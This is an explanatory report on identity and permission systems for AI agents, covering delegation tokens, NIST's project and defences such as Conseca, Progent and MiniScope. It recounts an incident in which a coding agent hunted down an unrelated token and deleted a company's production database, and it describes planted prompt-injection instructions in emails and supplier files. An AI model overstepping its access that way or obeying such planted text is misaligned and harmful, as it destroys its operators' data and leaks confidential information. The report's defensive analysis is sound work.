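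These are blog comments, and some of the commenters have a product or design to promote. The objection about permissions also isn't entirely new. An accountant who is allowed to make payments can make a fraudulent one, and no permission system can distinguish it from a legitimate one. But companies have other ways to restrain accountants, such as training and the threat of dismissal, and engineers can read and test ordinary software. These safeguards are less available for agents, so the objection is stronger for agents than for people or ordinary software.

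A commenter from Atsign, another vendor, agreed with NIST that the problems are old but doubted that guidance would fix them. They said people choose the insecure method because it is the fastest way to get an agent working "on a Friday afternoon", so the secure method has to be made easier.

### An agent that found a key

In April 2026 the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. PocketOS's founder, Crane, gives the company's side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Abdelwahab gives the side of Railway, which hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

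The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It decided to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume. It needed access to Railway to do that, so it searched the machine and found a token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token gave full access to the company's Railway account. A single request that Crane says took nine seconds deleted the volume, which held the production data, and made its backups unavailable too.

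Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a weaker token. Crane writes that every Railway token has complete power. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace or project, though he concedes that Railway's screens didn't make the choice obvious. They seem to have different limits in mind. The tokens Abdelwahab describes restrict which project a program can reach, whereas Crane wanted a token that could only change domains. A token limited to PocketOS's production project would presumably still have let the agent delete that project's data.

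Railway recovered the database, and Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS has all its data back. Crane published his post before the recovery, a little over 30 hours after the deletion, when he had only a three-month-old backup and his customers were rebuilding their bookings from payment records and emails. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident database, still lists "significant data loss", which fits Crane's early account better than the outcome.

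Railway's website already held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but its API deleted data immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same delay for the API. This is a good fix because it works no matter who sends the request or which token they use. It doesn't limit what the token can do, although Abdelwahab says Railway will reconsider how it presents the options.

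Both NIST's critics and its supporters can cite this case as support. The token was permanent, too powerful and stored in a file, all of which Fisher and Galluzzo warn about. But the company's own agent, rather than a thief, picked it up while trying to do its job.

### Where the comparison with service accounts fails

*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) argues that service accounts are meant for programs with known behaviour, and that broad permissions become dangerous once the program can adapt. In its hypothetical example, a team in a hurry gives a purchasing assistant an old service account with wide rights, and the assistant changes suppliers' bank details while cleaning up some data. An ordinary purchasing program with the same account would do that only if somebody had programmed it to.

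This makes an unused permission riskier for an agent than for an ordinary program. If a payroll program has the right to delete a database but no code that does so, the right is harmless until an attacker takes over the account. Microsoft's test application had permissions like this, and they became a problem only when an intruder exploited them. An agent may use such a permission on its own, as Cursor did with the token it found, so the permission is a risk even without a break-in.

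It also weakens a standard method for removing surplus permissions, which is to check what an account has used over several months and revoke the rest. That works well for a program that does the same thing every night. But an agent that needed only the booking records all spring may have good reason to open the payments ledger in June, and its past use won't show whether it should.

Where keys are stored also matters more with agents. A fixed program reads only the files that its code names, so a key in another folder is safe from it. An agent with access to a developer's computer can search the whole disk. GitGuardian's figure is about eight copies per working secret, so the search will probably often be short. Removing old keys from the machines where agents run may therefore do more good than any change to the agent's own account.

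Expiry still helps. If the PocketOS token had lasted only a day, it would probably have expired before the agent found it. But short lifetimes mainly protect against credentials that people have forgotten or lost. They do little about the token an agent is using now, because even a five-minute token leaves ample time for a mistake that takes nine seconds.

Rotating credentials could also cause problems. When a fixed program's credential stops working, the program usually reports an error and stops, and somebody investigates. Crane's agent instead looked for a way around its credential problem. One incident can't show how often agents do this, and a well-designed agent would stop and ask. But a company that revokes thousands of credentials at once should test what its agents do when a login fails, which it rarely needed to do for a payroll program.

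The owner's name, the list of dependents, the separation of test from production, the narrow permission and Cloudflare's lesson about credentials that seem unused all carry over to agents. Bradshaw would add a written mandate and a stated level of autonomy for each agent. Some of what he asks for, such as a named sponsor, would have improved service accounts too. The PocketOS token had another defect that no sponsor or mandate could fix. Railway could tell from the token which account a request came from, but not that an agent had sent it or which agent. Abdelwahab writes that the request looked the same to Railway's servers as one from a person or a build script.

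## Whose identity should an agent act under?

PocketOS's agent had no identity of its own. Companies can arrange their agents' identities in several ways, which differ in how much work they create and how much a thief gains from one stolen credential.

### Four arrangements

The quickest option is to let an agent use the login of the employee it works for. This works with every existing system because none has to be able to recognize agents. But the log then shows only the employee, which is called *impersonation*. The agent can also do everything the employee can. If a finance director gives an agent her login so that it can tidy her calendar, the agent can also approve payments. NIST's August post adds that sharing a login undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove later who did something. The director could blame the agent for a payment she made herself, or be blamed for one she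 knew nothing about.

Many agents can also share one account, which then needs every permission that any of them needs. If each of the example fleet's 40 templates needs ten entitlements that no other template needs, the shared account holds 400, and every agent has 390 it doesn't need. Sharing still seems to be common. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures in which 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared API keys, only 21.9% treat agents as independent identities, and the rest let agents use human credentials. These figures come from another publication, so they are only a rough guide.

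A third option is to give each template one identity that all its running copies share. Finally, each instance or each task can have its own identity.

| Arrangement | What the log can show | What one stolen credential exposes | Administrative work in the example fleet | Fit with existing systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's login | The employee only | Everything the employee can do | Almost none | Works everywhere |
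| One shared account | That some agent acted | Everything any of the agents can do | One account, but changing its key disrupts every agent | Works everywhere |
| One identity per template | The design, but not which copy | One template's permissions, for everyone it serves | 40 identities | Most systems can treat it as an ordinary application |
| One identity per instance or task | The exact copy or job | One copy's or job's access, often for minutes | 4,000 instances or 200,000 tasks a day, which only software can handle | Needs automatic issuing, and some outside services accept only a fixed key |

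The last two arrangements work best together. People can set permissions for 40 templates, and software can then give each running copy a credential and each task a narrower token. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a similar approach, in which each running instance has an identity derived from a description of its code, configuration and policy. It accepts a service account with narrow permissions for low-risk agents, such as those that answer common questions from public information. Spruce Systems (2026), which sells identity software, told NIST that every agent needs a unique identifier within the environment where it runs. The environment would supply the agent's identity and permissions together, as it already supplies storage and computing power.

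An agent with its own identity may act on its own authority or on somebody else's. The Coalition separates an agent's *own rights* from its *delegated rights*. An agent that counts stock every night can use its own rights, since nobody in particular asked for the count. An agent that opens a customer's record at an employee's request should use delegated rights, so that it can't open a record the employee couldn't.

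### How delegation works

The usual method is *token exchange*, an OAuth extension defined in RFC 8693. A program sends a token it already has to a token server, which returns a new one with different limits. The new token can name both the person and the agent acting for them.

Suppose Ana, who buys stock for the shop, asks a planning agent to compare prices from 20 suppliers and draft an order. Ana can read 300 suppliers' price files and approve orders. She logs in, and the token server gives the agent a token that lets it read the 20 suppliers' files and draft orders but not approve them.

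The planner then starts 20 subagents, one per supplier. The platform gives each subagent a credential that proves its identity but carries none of Ana's authority. To give subagent 7 some of that authority, the planner sends the token server its own token, a short-lived proof of subagent 7's identity, and a request for access to supplier 7's file. The server checks that the token and the proof are genuine and that the planner's token covers the requested access, then issues a new token for subagent 7. The planner should make this request itself, because otherwise it would first have to give the subagent its own, broader token.

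Supplier 7's file turns out to be in Portuguese, so subagent 7 passes one page to a translation agent by the same method.

| Field | Planner's token | Subagent 7's token | Translator's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person (`sub`) | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| Agent now acting (`act`) | planner-3 | quotes-7 | translate-2 |
| Earlier agents (inside `act`) | None | planner-3 | quotes-7, planner-3 |
| Permissions (`scope`) | Read prices, draft orders | Read prices | Read prices |
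| Detailed limits (`authorization_details`) | Suppliers 1 to 20 | Supplier 7 | One page from supplier 7 |
| Where it works (`aud`) | Purchasing system | Price database | Price database |
| Lifetime | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 minute |

The other 19 subagents' tokens differ from subagent 7's only in the agent and supplier they name. Ana's one request produced 22 tokens in total. A thief who steals subagent 7's token can see one supplier's prices for at most five minutes, whereas a thief with Ana's login could see 300 suppliers' prices and approve orders.

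The planner may take only actions that Ana may take, subagent 7 only those that the planner may take, and the translator only those that subagent 7 may take. The Coalition also wants the receiving system to check both the agent's permissions and the person's. If the shop has barred all translation agents from price data, the translator's request should fail even though Ana could read the page herself.

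The standard, RFC 8693, doesn't guarantee most of this. The token server's policy determines whether a new token must be narrower than the old one. A server that only prevents tokens from getting broader would let the planner request access to all 20 suppliers for every subagent. The shop needs another rule, such as limiting each token for a price-comparison subagent to one supplier.

Under RFC 8693, a service deciding whether to allow a request may consider only the person, the agent now acting and the token's other main fields, not the list of earlier agents. That list can help an investigator, but an organization that wants to stop work from passing through more than three agents should enforce the limit at the token server, before it issues the fourth token.

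Narrow tokens don't limit what agents share with one another, either. Together, the 20 subagents can read everything the planner can, and they can share it in messages. The Coalition lists this as a threat because two agents that exchange data may do something that neither could do alone. If one subagent can read prices and another can email suppliers, a confidential price can leave the company without either agent exceeding its permissions.

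Naming Ana in every token can also reduce her privacy. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, worries that identifiers like these will let different services connect one person's activities, much as advertisers track people across websites. An agent's request can also reveal more than a visit to a web page. One of Flanagan's examples is an agent looking for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a price limit and gets its user to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline doesn't need all of that, and it may not need to know who gave the agent its instructions. A service can check that an agent has authority for an action without learning the person's identity. The shop can therefore keep Ana's name in the tokens its own systems read and give outside suppliers a token that identifies only the shop.

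### The confused deputy

Delegation also addresses an old security problem. A *confused deputy* is a program that misuses its rights at the request of someone who has fewer. Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to a system folder that held both its usage statistics and the billing records. A user told the compiler to save its debugging output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's rights.

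An AI agent can easily end up in the compiler's position because it takes requests from anyone in plain language. Suppose the shop's support agent can read every customer's record, and a customer asks where his ex-wife's last parcel went. If the database checks only the agent's identity, it returns her new address. The agent might refuse to look, but then only a language model's judgement protects her. If the request carries a token that names the customer, the database can refuse because he has no right to her record.

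This works only if the person's identity reaches the database. The Coalition therefore wants a check at every step and again at the final tool or data store, not only at the gateway where a request comes in. South wrote in 2025 that MCP, which connects models to tools, did not fully standardize how a tool server logs in to the service behind it, such as GitHub or Salesforce, and that companies often built their own method. If a company puts one powerful GitHub key on the tool server and uses it for everyone, GitHub can't distinguish an intern's request from the chief engineer's, and the tool server becomes the deputy.

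Naming the user in an agent's token does not prevent actions that the user is allowed to take but never wanted. Suppose supplier 7 hides an instruction in its price file telling the reader to look up supplier 8's prices and quote them in its reply. Subagent 7 follows the instruction. Its token correctly names Ana, who is allowed to read supplier 8's prices, so a check on Ana's rights would pass. The attack fails only because the token is limited to supplier 7. A company therefore needs both protections, because adding users' names to tokens with broad permissions stops the prying customer but still leaves the company exposed to the dishonest supplier.

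### Agents that serve several people

Ana's planner works for one person, but an agent in a team's chat channel may take requests from ten people with different permissions, and all of them can see every answer it posts. OAuth is designed for one user to authorize one program, and South found no popular protocol for shared agents.

One way to run an agent in a shared channel is to give it only the permissions that everyone in the channel has. This is safe, but when an intern joins, the agent may lose access to the files that made it useful. Another way is to use the permissions of whoever asks. The intern then can't use the agent to open restricted files, but can still read its replies to colleagues who have more access. A third way is to give the agent its own fixed permissions and admit only people who are allowed to see everything it can see. This is the easiest to check, but the company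 will need more agents, each serving fewer people.

The agent's memory makes the second option harder. If the agent reads a salary file for Ana in the morning, the file's contents may still be in its working text when the intern asks a question in the afternoon. No new request goes to the file store, so no access check takes place. In one of the Coalition's failure scenarios, an analytics agent reuses one customer's data in another customer's work. The Coalition attributes this to identities and permissions that don't separate the customers well enough. For the chat agent, the simplest protection is to start a fresh session for each person.

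Booth and colleagues also ask how a system should judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, and whether the user may see the result. For example, an employee may be allowed to see the number of staff and the total salary bill for each office. If an office has only one employee, the two figures together reveal that person's salary, and permissions set on each file separately can't prevent this.

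### What the newer standards add

Several standards each cover part of this. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives a running program its first credential without a stored password. When the program starts, the SPIFFE software checks facts the program can't easily fake, such as its machine and cloud account, and issues a short-lived certificate. If Ana's 20 subagents are 20 model conversations inside one process, SPIFFE gives them all the same identity, and the software that runs them has to distinguish them itself.

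WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It works on how programs with identities like these prove who they are to each other when a request crosses several systems.

The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant covers access to another company's software. Suppose Ana's planner needs a spreadsheet in an outside application that the shop pays for. The shop's login server issues a signed statement about Ana that only that application's token server will accept, and the planner exchanges it for an access token. Ana doesn't have to click through a consent screen, and the shop's administrators decide which applications can connect. Okta markets this design as Cross App Access.

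Transaction Tokens carry the details of one request to each service that handles it inside a company. If the token is for a refund on order 5512, the payments service could refuse to refund order 5513, even if an agent along the way asked for it.

In August 2026, NIST described SPIFFE and OAuth as already usable, WIMSE and the Identity Assertion grant as emerging, and Transaction Tokens as exploratory work on carrying authority along a chain. A company can try the last three, but their details are likely to change.

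Proposals specifically for agents are at an earlier stage. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, so a draft's existence is little evidence of support. AIMS, a draft submitted to the WIMSE group, combines existing standards into one architecture, with credentials that carry two identities and rules for an agent's whole lifecycle. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April 2026, its security sections were still marked "TODO". *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), another individual draft, would let an investigator reconstruct the chain from a user's intent to the final action. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) requested a meeting on that subject, which the IETF declined in July. The IETF evidently changed its decision, because Flanagan describes an AUDIT session at its November meeting in San Francisco. Such a session is meant to gauge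 whether there is enough interest to form a working group, so a finished standard is probably years away.

Basic terms are also unsettled. Flanagan reports that at the November meeting, the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed what OAuth's client identifier identifies. A client identifier is the name a program gives when it asks for a token. The standards community has not always distinguished a piece of software from one running copy of it, which for agents is the difference between a template and an instance.

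### Two products

Companies can already buy agent identities from the large cloud providers without waiting for the IETF. Microsoft and Amazon both introduced products in 2025, and these solve different parts of the problem.

In Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a developer creates a template called a "blueprint", and each agent identity is created from one. The agent identities have no credentials of their own, so the blueprint uses its credential to obtain tokens for them, either with an agent's own permissions or on behalf of a signed-in user. An administrator can set a rule once for the blueprint, or disable it to stop every agent made from it. This suits a large fleet, but it also makes the blueprint's credential a valuable target, since whoever steals it can request tokens for all of those agents. Separate agent identities can let the logs distinguish one agent from another, but they don't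 limit the damage from such a theft.

Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Identity gives each agent an identity and stores users' credentials for outside services in a vault. To retrieve one, the agent presents a token that identifies both itself and the user, and the vault releases only the credential stored for that pair. An agent that serves Ana and an intern therefore can't use Ana's access while working for the intern. This protection depends on how the developer identifies the user. A signed login token proves who the user is, but the product also accepts a plain user ID, which is only as reliable as the code that supplies it.

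Nvidia has since joined them. Jadhav (2026), in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, reports that its Open Agent Safety Platform combines controls on a running agent with optional monitoring in hardware. South warned in 2025 that if every vendor built its own kind of agent identity, developers would have to connect each pair of systems separately, and each system would have its own weaknesses. A company with one agent in Microsoft's directory and another in Amazon's already has a version of this problem, because neither directory lets it set one rule that covers both.

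### NIST's project

NIST's cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, wants to show how existing products and standards can work together. In a February 2026 concept paper, it asked for public comments by April 2 on identification, authentication, authorization, auditing and prompt injection. It has since put a summary of the 600-plus responses on an online resource hub, where it publishes material and takes feedback continuously.

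The paper lists only standards that existed before the project. Besides MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE, they include OpenID Connect, which adds login to OAuth, and SCIM, which companies use to create and delete accounts in many systems at once. Companies could use SCIM to delete an agent's accounts when they retire the agent, as they do when an employee leaves. The list also includes Next Generation Access Control, which represents permissions as a graph of users, objects and attributes. It supports delegation and can change rules in response to events.

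The paper suggests demonstrating three uses: office assistants, agents that respond to security alerts, and agents that write and deploy software. All three run inside one organization, and the project's first stage excludes agents from untrusted outside sources. Starting within one organization is sensible because it controls both ends of the exchange, but the hardest delegation problems are between companies.

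The center plans to produce a practice guide with working examples from its laboratory. For now, companies have only separate pieces of advice. In September, NIST (2026) finalized its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the agency's series of posts in October.

### Extend the old systems or build new ones?

The project assumes that existing standards are a good foundation, which is the main point in dispute. The Coalition for Secure AI shares that assumption, and its plan extends the systems companies already have. Companies would add fields for agents to the employee directory, issue certificates to agents from the certificate system, and add token exchange to the OAuth server.

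A strong practical argument for this is that Ana's tokens are useful only if the price database, and every other system an agent uses, can read them. Most of those systems already accept OAuth tokens or certificates, whereas anyone proposing a new design would have to persuade all their makers to support it. The developers of MCP, a protocol built from scratch for AI models, also ended up with an existing standard. South recounts that the first version had no authentication, and that they settled on OAuth after complaints.

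Otsuka and colleagues support their call for a new design with ratings of ten standards and guidance documents. They judged only one entry, WIMSE and SPIFFE together, ready for production. NIST calls WIMSE emerging, so the rating presumably rests on SPIFFE. The combined entry covers identity but not authorization. SAML, an older login standard, failed because it depends on a person using a browser. OAuth got a partial pass because it doesn't support chains of several hand-offs or link a token's permissions to an agent's skills.

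OAuth can record a chain, as Ana's tokens show, but it doesn't give the service at the end a way to confirm that every hand-off reduced the agent's access. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (draft, August 2026) explains that the limit often depends on the token issuer's policy, which an outside service can't verify from the token alone. This matters little inside the shop, because the price database trusts the shop's token server. A supplier's server has no such reason to trust it, and the two companies may never have made an agreement about agents. If each agent signed the restriction it added, the supplier could check the whole chain, provided it had a way to recognize the signatures.

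Ibrahim and Li (2026), who work at Huawei, propose a middle option in *Overlaying Governance*. They argue that a token is a poor record of delegation because its contents stay fixed while circumstances change, so they would store delegations as links in a graph. Many companies already use such graphs for permissions, with entries such as "Ana is a viewer of price file 7". The proposal adds entries such as "Ana delegates to planner-3" and "planner-3 delegates to quotes-7", each with conditions, such as a ten-second expiry or use only on the company's network. When quotes-7 requests the file, the system checks that Ana may read it under the existing rules, that each link from Ana to quotes-7 still holds, and that the delegation covers the file. If someone deletes the link between Ana and the planner, all 20 subagents lose access at their next request.

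This approach extends existing permissions without changing the old rules, but it departs from OAuth's way of delegating. Ibrahim and Li prove that adding the new links preserves existing access decisions, and they measure the extra delay on large artificial sets of permissions. They haven't shown how it performs in a working company. The graph helps only systems that can consult it, and the shop is unlikely to let a supplier consult its permissions.

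The case for extending existing systems is therefore strong for agents that stay inside one organization, as most of the example fleet's work probably does. There is no established solution for long chains between companies. The Coalition advises a company that relies on outside agents to at least limit the permissions it hands over and how long they last. In Ana's case, the shop would give a supplier's agent a token that covers one quote and expires in a few minutes, and would assume that the agent may pass it on.

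## Can permissions be set and checked separately for thousands of agents?

A token limited to one supplier's quote protects the shop only if someone chose that limit and a server enforces it. A server can check permissions millions of times a day, but a person or a program first has to decide what each agent may do.

### Checking each request

Zanzibar checks permissions for hundreds of Google services, including Calendar, Drive and YouTube. It stores permissions as short statements, such as "Ana is a viewer of price file 7". It held more than two trillion of these statements, and its checks peaked at about 4.2 million a second during one week in December 2018 (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, *Zanzibar*, 2019).

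The example fleet makes 8 million tool calls a day, an average of about 93 a second. Zanzibar's peak was about 45,000 times higher. One tool call can require several checks. A search, for example, has to check every document it might list, which Pang and colleagues put at tens to hundreds of checks. If every call needed 100 checks, the fleet would need 9,300 a second, still only 0.2% of Zanzibar's peak.

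The checks also add little delay. At the slowest point of that week, ordinary checks took a median of about 3 milliseconds, with a 95th percentile of 11 milliseconds and a 99.9th percentile of 93. Checks of 11 milliseconds each would add less than half a second to a task with 40 calls.

Newer figures are higher. IT Brew's *How AWS IAM stays busy behind the scenes* (2025) reports that the access management service of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, handled 1.2 billion calls a second in June 2025, up from about 400 million in 2021. *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a third party's summary of a company talk, gives 2 billion a second for later that year. AWS has also tested its new authorization engine against quadrillions of real decisions and proved mathematically that it applies a customer's rules correctly, but a correct engine will still enforce a bad rule.

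A company can check each agent's permissions separately without the 10,000 servers Google uses. Ibrahim and Li ran an open-source system modelled on Zanzibar, Google's permission system, on one machine with a laptop processor. With about 786,000 stored statements, the median check took just under 7 milliseconds.

Zanzibar gets much of its speed by checking permissions against nearby copies of its data, which can be seconds out of date. Suppose Ana removes a colleague from a folder and then adds a confidential file. A check against an old copy could still let the colleague open the file. Zanzibar prevents this by storing a timestamp with each version of the file and never using permissions older than that timestamp.

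AWS changes permissions and checks them on separate systems, and it advises customers not to make critical work depend on changes. A fleet that rewrote its central permissions before each of its 200,000 daily tasks would go against that advice. Short-lived tokens fit better, because AWS's token service is part of the system that checks permissions.

This capacity is useless if no one requests the check. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several frameworks for building agents and found that, by default, they controlled which tools an agent had but did not authorize each call. With these defaults, a developer could give the support agent a refund tool without any check on whose refund it issued.

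### Deciding who gets what

The example fleet has 4,000 agents and 200 protected resources, so there are 800,000 agent-resource pairs, each needing a decision to allow or deny access. At one minute per decision, a full-time employee would need more than six years. If the organization sets permissions for agent templates instead of individual agents, there are only 8,000 decisions, and the same employee would finish in a little over three weeks.

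But then every instance of a template has the same rights, so a support agent helping a customer in Lisbon can also open the record of a customer in Oslo. To prevent that without going back to 800,000 decisions, the shop needs general rules that give different agents different rights. There are three common ways to write them.

| Model | What the decision depends on | Example rule |
|---|---|---|
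| Role-based | The agent's job | An agent with the role "support" may read customer records. |
| Attribute-based | Facts about the agent, the resource and the moment | An agent may read a customer's record if both belong to the same region and the customer has an open case. |
| Relationship-based | Links between people, agents and resources | An agent may read a customer's record if it acts for the employee who handles that customer's case. |

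Roles are easy to understand, but they multiply when agents differ in several ways at once, a problem security specialists call *role explosion*. If support agents vary by region (six), refund limit (three) and access to payment details (yes or no), the shop needs 36 roles for support alone, and 1,440 if all 40 templates vary in the same way. Deciding each role's access to each of 200 resources brings the shop back to 288,000 decisions.

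One attribute-based rule can replace all six regional versions of a role, but somebody then has to keep every agent's region and every case's status correct, because a wrong entry can now give an agent access it shouldn't have. It is also harder to find out who can read a particular record, because that may change when a case closes.

An advantage of relationship-based rules is that ordinary work creates many of the links. When a manager assigns a case to Ana, her agent also gets access to it. Only about 1,500 rule files, with a median length of about 500 lines, govern Zanzibar's two trillion statements. People presumably wrote the rule files, but most of the statements must have been created as users shared files and photos. Zanzibar can also list everyone who has access to an object.

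A company can use more than one access-control model. Ibrahim and Li point out that a relationship-based system can represent roles as groups, and many attributes as conditions on a link. Several Google services use role-based rules built on top of Zanzibar.

None of these models removes permissions that agents no longer need. If the support template gets access to the payments ledger in March to fix a backlog of refunds, it will probably still have that access in December. Each addition may have been right when somebody made it. *CreepScope* (2026) measures the authorization that agents keep after using it, and treats authorizing each action correctly and keeping least privilege over time as different properties. If each of the example fleet's templates gained one entitlement a month and lost none, the fleet would grow from 40,000 entitlements to 88,000 in a year. The usual remedy is a quarterly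 access review, which is unnecessary for permissions that expire when the task ends.

### Deriving permissions from the task

Several research systems work out an agent's permissions from its task. They differ mainly in what they read before deciding.

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system in which a language model writes a policy before the agent starts. The model sees the user's request, descriptions of the tools, and information the developer has marked as trustworthy, such as file names and email addresses. It doesn't see the contents of emails, where an attacker could hide instructions. The model writes down whether the agent may use each command, with which arguments, and why. Ordinary code then enforces the policy.

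The test of Conseca covered 20 office tasks, each run five times. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, and none under a fixed policy that blocked every change. A fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion scored 12.2, but it didn't stop the agent from obeying a planted email that asked it to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one where the user had asked the agent to act on urgent emails. The test is small and the model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, is old, so the scores show that the idea can work but not how often it would.

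Conseca's weakness is that it has to predict the whole task from the request. If Ana asks her agent to follow the instructions in her manager's email, the policy model can't predict which permissions the agent will need. The shop also has to trust the developer's judgement about which information an attacker can't influence.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy change as the agent learns more. In its example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to Slack, so the model proposes adding tools to read email and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name. One of the recent messages then contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to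 an outsider. If the model is deceived by this instruction, it proposes adding a tool to send email.

Before each policy change, Progent uses a solver (a program that tests whether any values can satisfy a logical formula) to look for a tool call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. It applies the new policy automatically only if no such call exists. The limit on Slack posts passes this test. The two additions fail it, so they need approval. The approver can accept the first and refuse the second.

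Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data that AI agents read while doing office, banking and travel tasks. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. The agents still completed about as many ordinary tasks as they did without it. In these runs, the researchers approved every addition to the policies automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded.

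Most of the protection came from the first policy, which the model writes before reading anything an attacker could have changed. On its own, this policy cut successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. This supports Conseca's approach for tasks that the user describes fully.

Only 6% of Progent's policy changes needed approval, which Shi and colleagues consider a low burden. It is low for one user, but if each of the example fleet's 200,000 daily tasks produced one change, the shop would have to approve or refuse 12,000 changes a day. At 30 seconds each, that would take 100 hours a day, and tired reviewers may start to behave like the careless user in the test. The shop would probably have to refuse most additions automatically and accept that some tasks fail.

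*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) chooses permissions by solving an optimization problem instead of using a language model. The agent first submits a plan that lists its tool calls. MiniScope looks up which OAuth permissions cover each call and ranks a permission as broader if it covers more calls. It then finds the narrowest set of permissions that covers the plan and asks the user to approve any new ones. The agent never holds the user's credentials.

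In tests on ten applications, including Gmail and Slack, MiniScope added 1–6% to the time a task took. Commercial language models asked to choose permissions matched MiniScope's choices in 70–83% of cases, and open models in 20–34%. The comparison counted any difference from MiniScope's choice as a mistake, and most of the commercial models' mistakes gave the agent too much access. The models date from 2025, so newer ones might well do better. Cost is another reason to avoid using them for this, since a model added about $0.063 per request for tasks that involve several applications, which would come to $12,600 a day for the example fleet.

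Zhu and colleagues also applied their method to connectors, which let ChatGPT and Claude use other companies' services. Six connectors had more access than their advertised functions required.

| Connector | Operations its permissions allowed | Operations under the smallest sufficient permissions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
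| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's connectors for Gmail and Google Calendar only offered features for reading emails and events, but their permissions also allowed changing and deleting them. Since MiniScope chose from permissions the services already offered, the developers could have requested narrower permissions.

MiniScope assumes that users make sensible decisions and that each service's tools do what their descriptions say. In a simulation of three months of Gmail requests, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. MiniScope also can't limit an agent more narrowly than the service's own permissions allow. If Slack offers a single permission for sending messages, an agent that needs to message Ana can message anyone in the workspace.

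Even the smallest set of permissions that a plan requires may also be more than the task needs. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways to write a report, one that processes approved records on the company's own machines and one that sends a larger dataset to an outside service. The second plan may require all of its permissions, but a better plan would have avoided them. They suggest looking first for an adequate plan that fits the permissions the agent already has.

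There may not be a single smallest set of permissions either. Suppose an agent can find an invoice by reading either Ana's mailbox or the finance team's shared folder. Neither permission includes the other, so somebody has to judge which is more sensitive. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope settles such cases with a cost formula, without discussing whether its answer is unique.

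Ibrahim and Li's compositional framework uses a graph of delegations and sets two conditions for access to a file, neither of which involves interpreting the task. There must be an unbroken chain of delegations to the agent from a person who may open the file, and the agent must have an active session in the part of the organization that the file belongs to. Ibrahim and Li prove that no agent can get access in their model without meeting both conditions.

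The experiments measured speed, not resistance to attack. They ran 1,000 operations on each of two artificial versions of real permission systems, Google Drive's and Slack's, with up to 500 agents. A fifth of the operations added new delegations. In the largest case, adding agents made the median check take 1.3 times as long and the mean check 2.2 times as long, so a minority of checks slowed down much more than the rest. Adding a delegation took a median of 4.5 to 9.4 milliseconds. The shop would have to trust the component that writes links into the graph and make sure every request goes through a check.

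*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* observes that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate authorization systems for agents. It proposes measuring wrongly refused requests, delay and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. Each experiment above measures only some of these, so the results don't show which system is best.

### When the model writes a bad policy

Conseca and Progent both rely on a language model to write rules, and models make mistakes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's guarantees depend on correct policies, which people also find hard to write, and that malicious text in a tool's output might cause an update to loosen those policies. The solver now catches any loosening, but it can't detect a first policy that was too broad.

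In an example policy from Tsai and Bagdasarian, the written explanation is narrower than the rule the software enforces. The policy lets an agent reply to urgent work emails. Its explanation limits recipients to users on a list of work addresses, but the rule accepts any address that contains "@work.com". That includes people who aren't on the list and addresses at "work.com.example.net", which belongs to a different domain. A reviewer who read only the explanation would approve the broader rule without knowing it.

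The usual reply is that fixed outer limits can contain such errors. In Progent, a company can write permanent rules that apply before the model's policy, so no task can unlock a tool the company has forbidden. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a similar design, in which the agent's role determines the most it can be allowed to do and a classifier selects permissions within that limit for each task.

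Shi and colleagues state that Progent never allows a call that the fixed rules don't allow, but their algorithm doesn't guarantee this. When no fixed rule applies to a call, Progent passes it to the model's policy, which may allow it. Only explicit prohibitions are certain to hold, so a company that lists only the permitted tools can't rely on Progent to block the rest.

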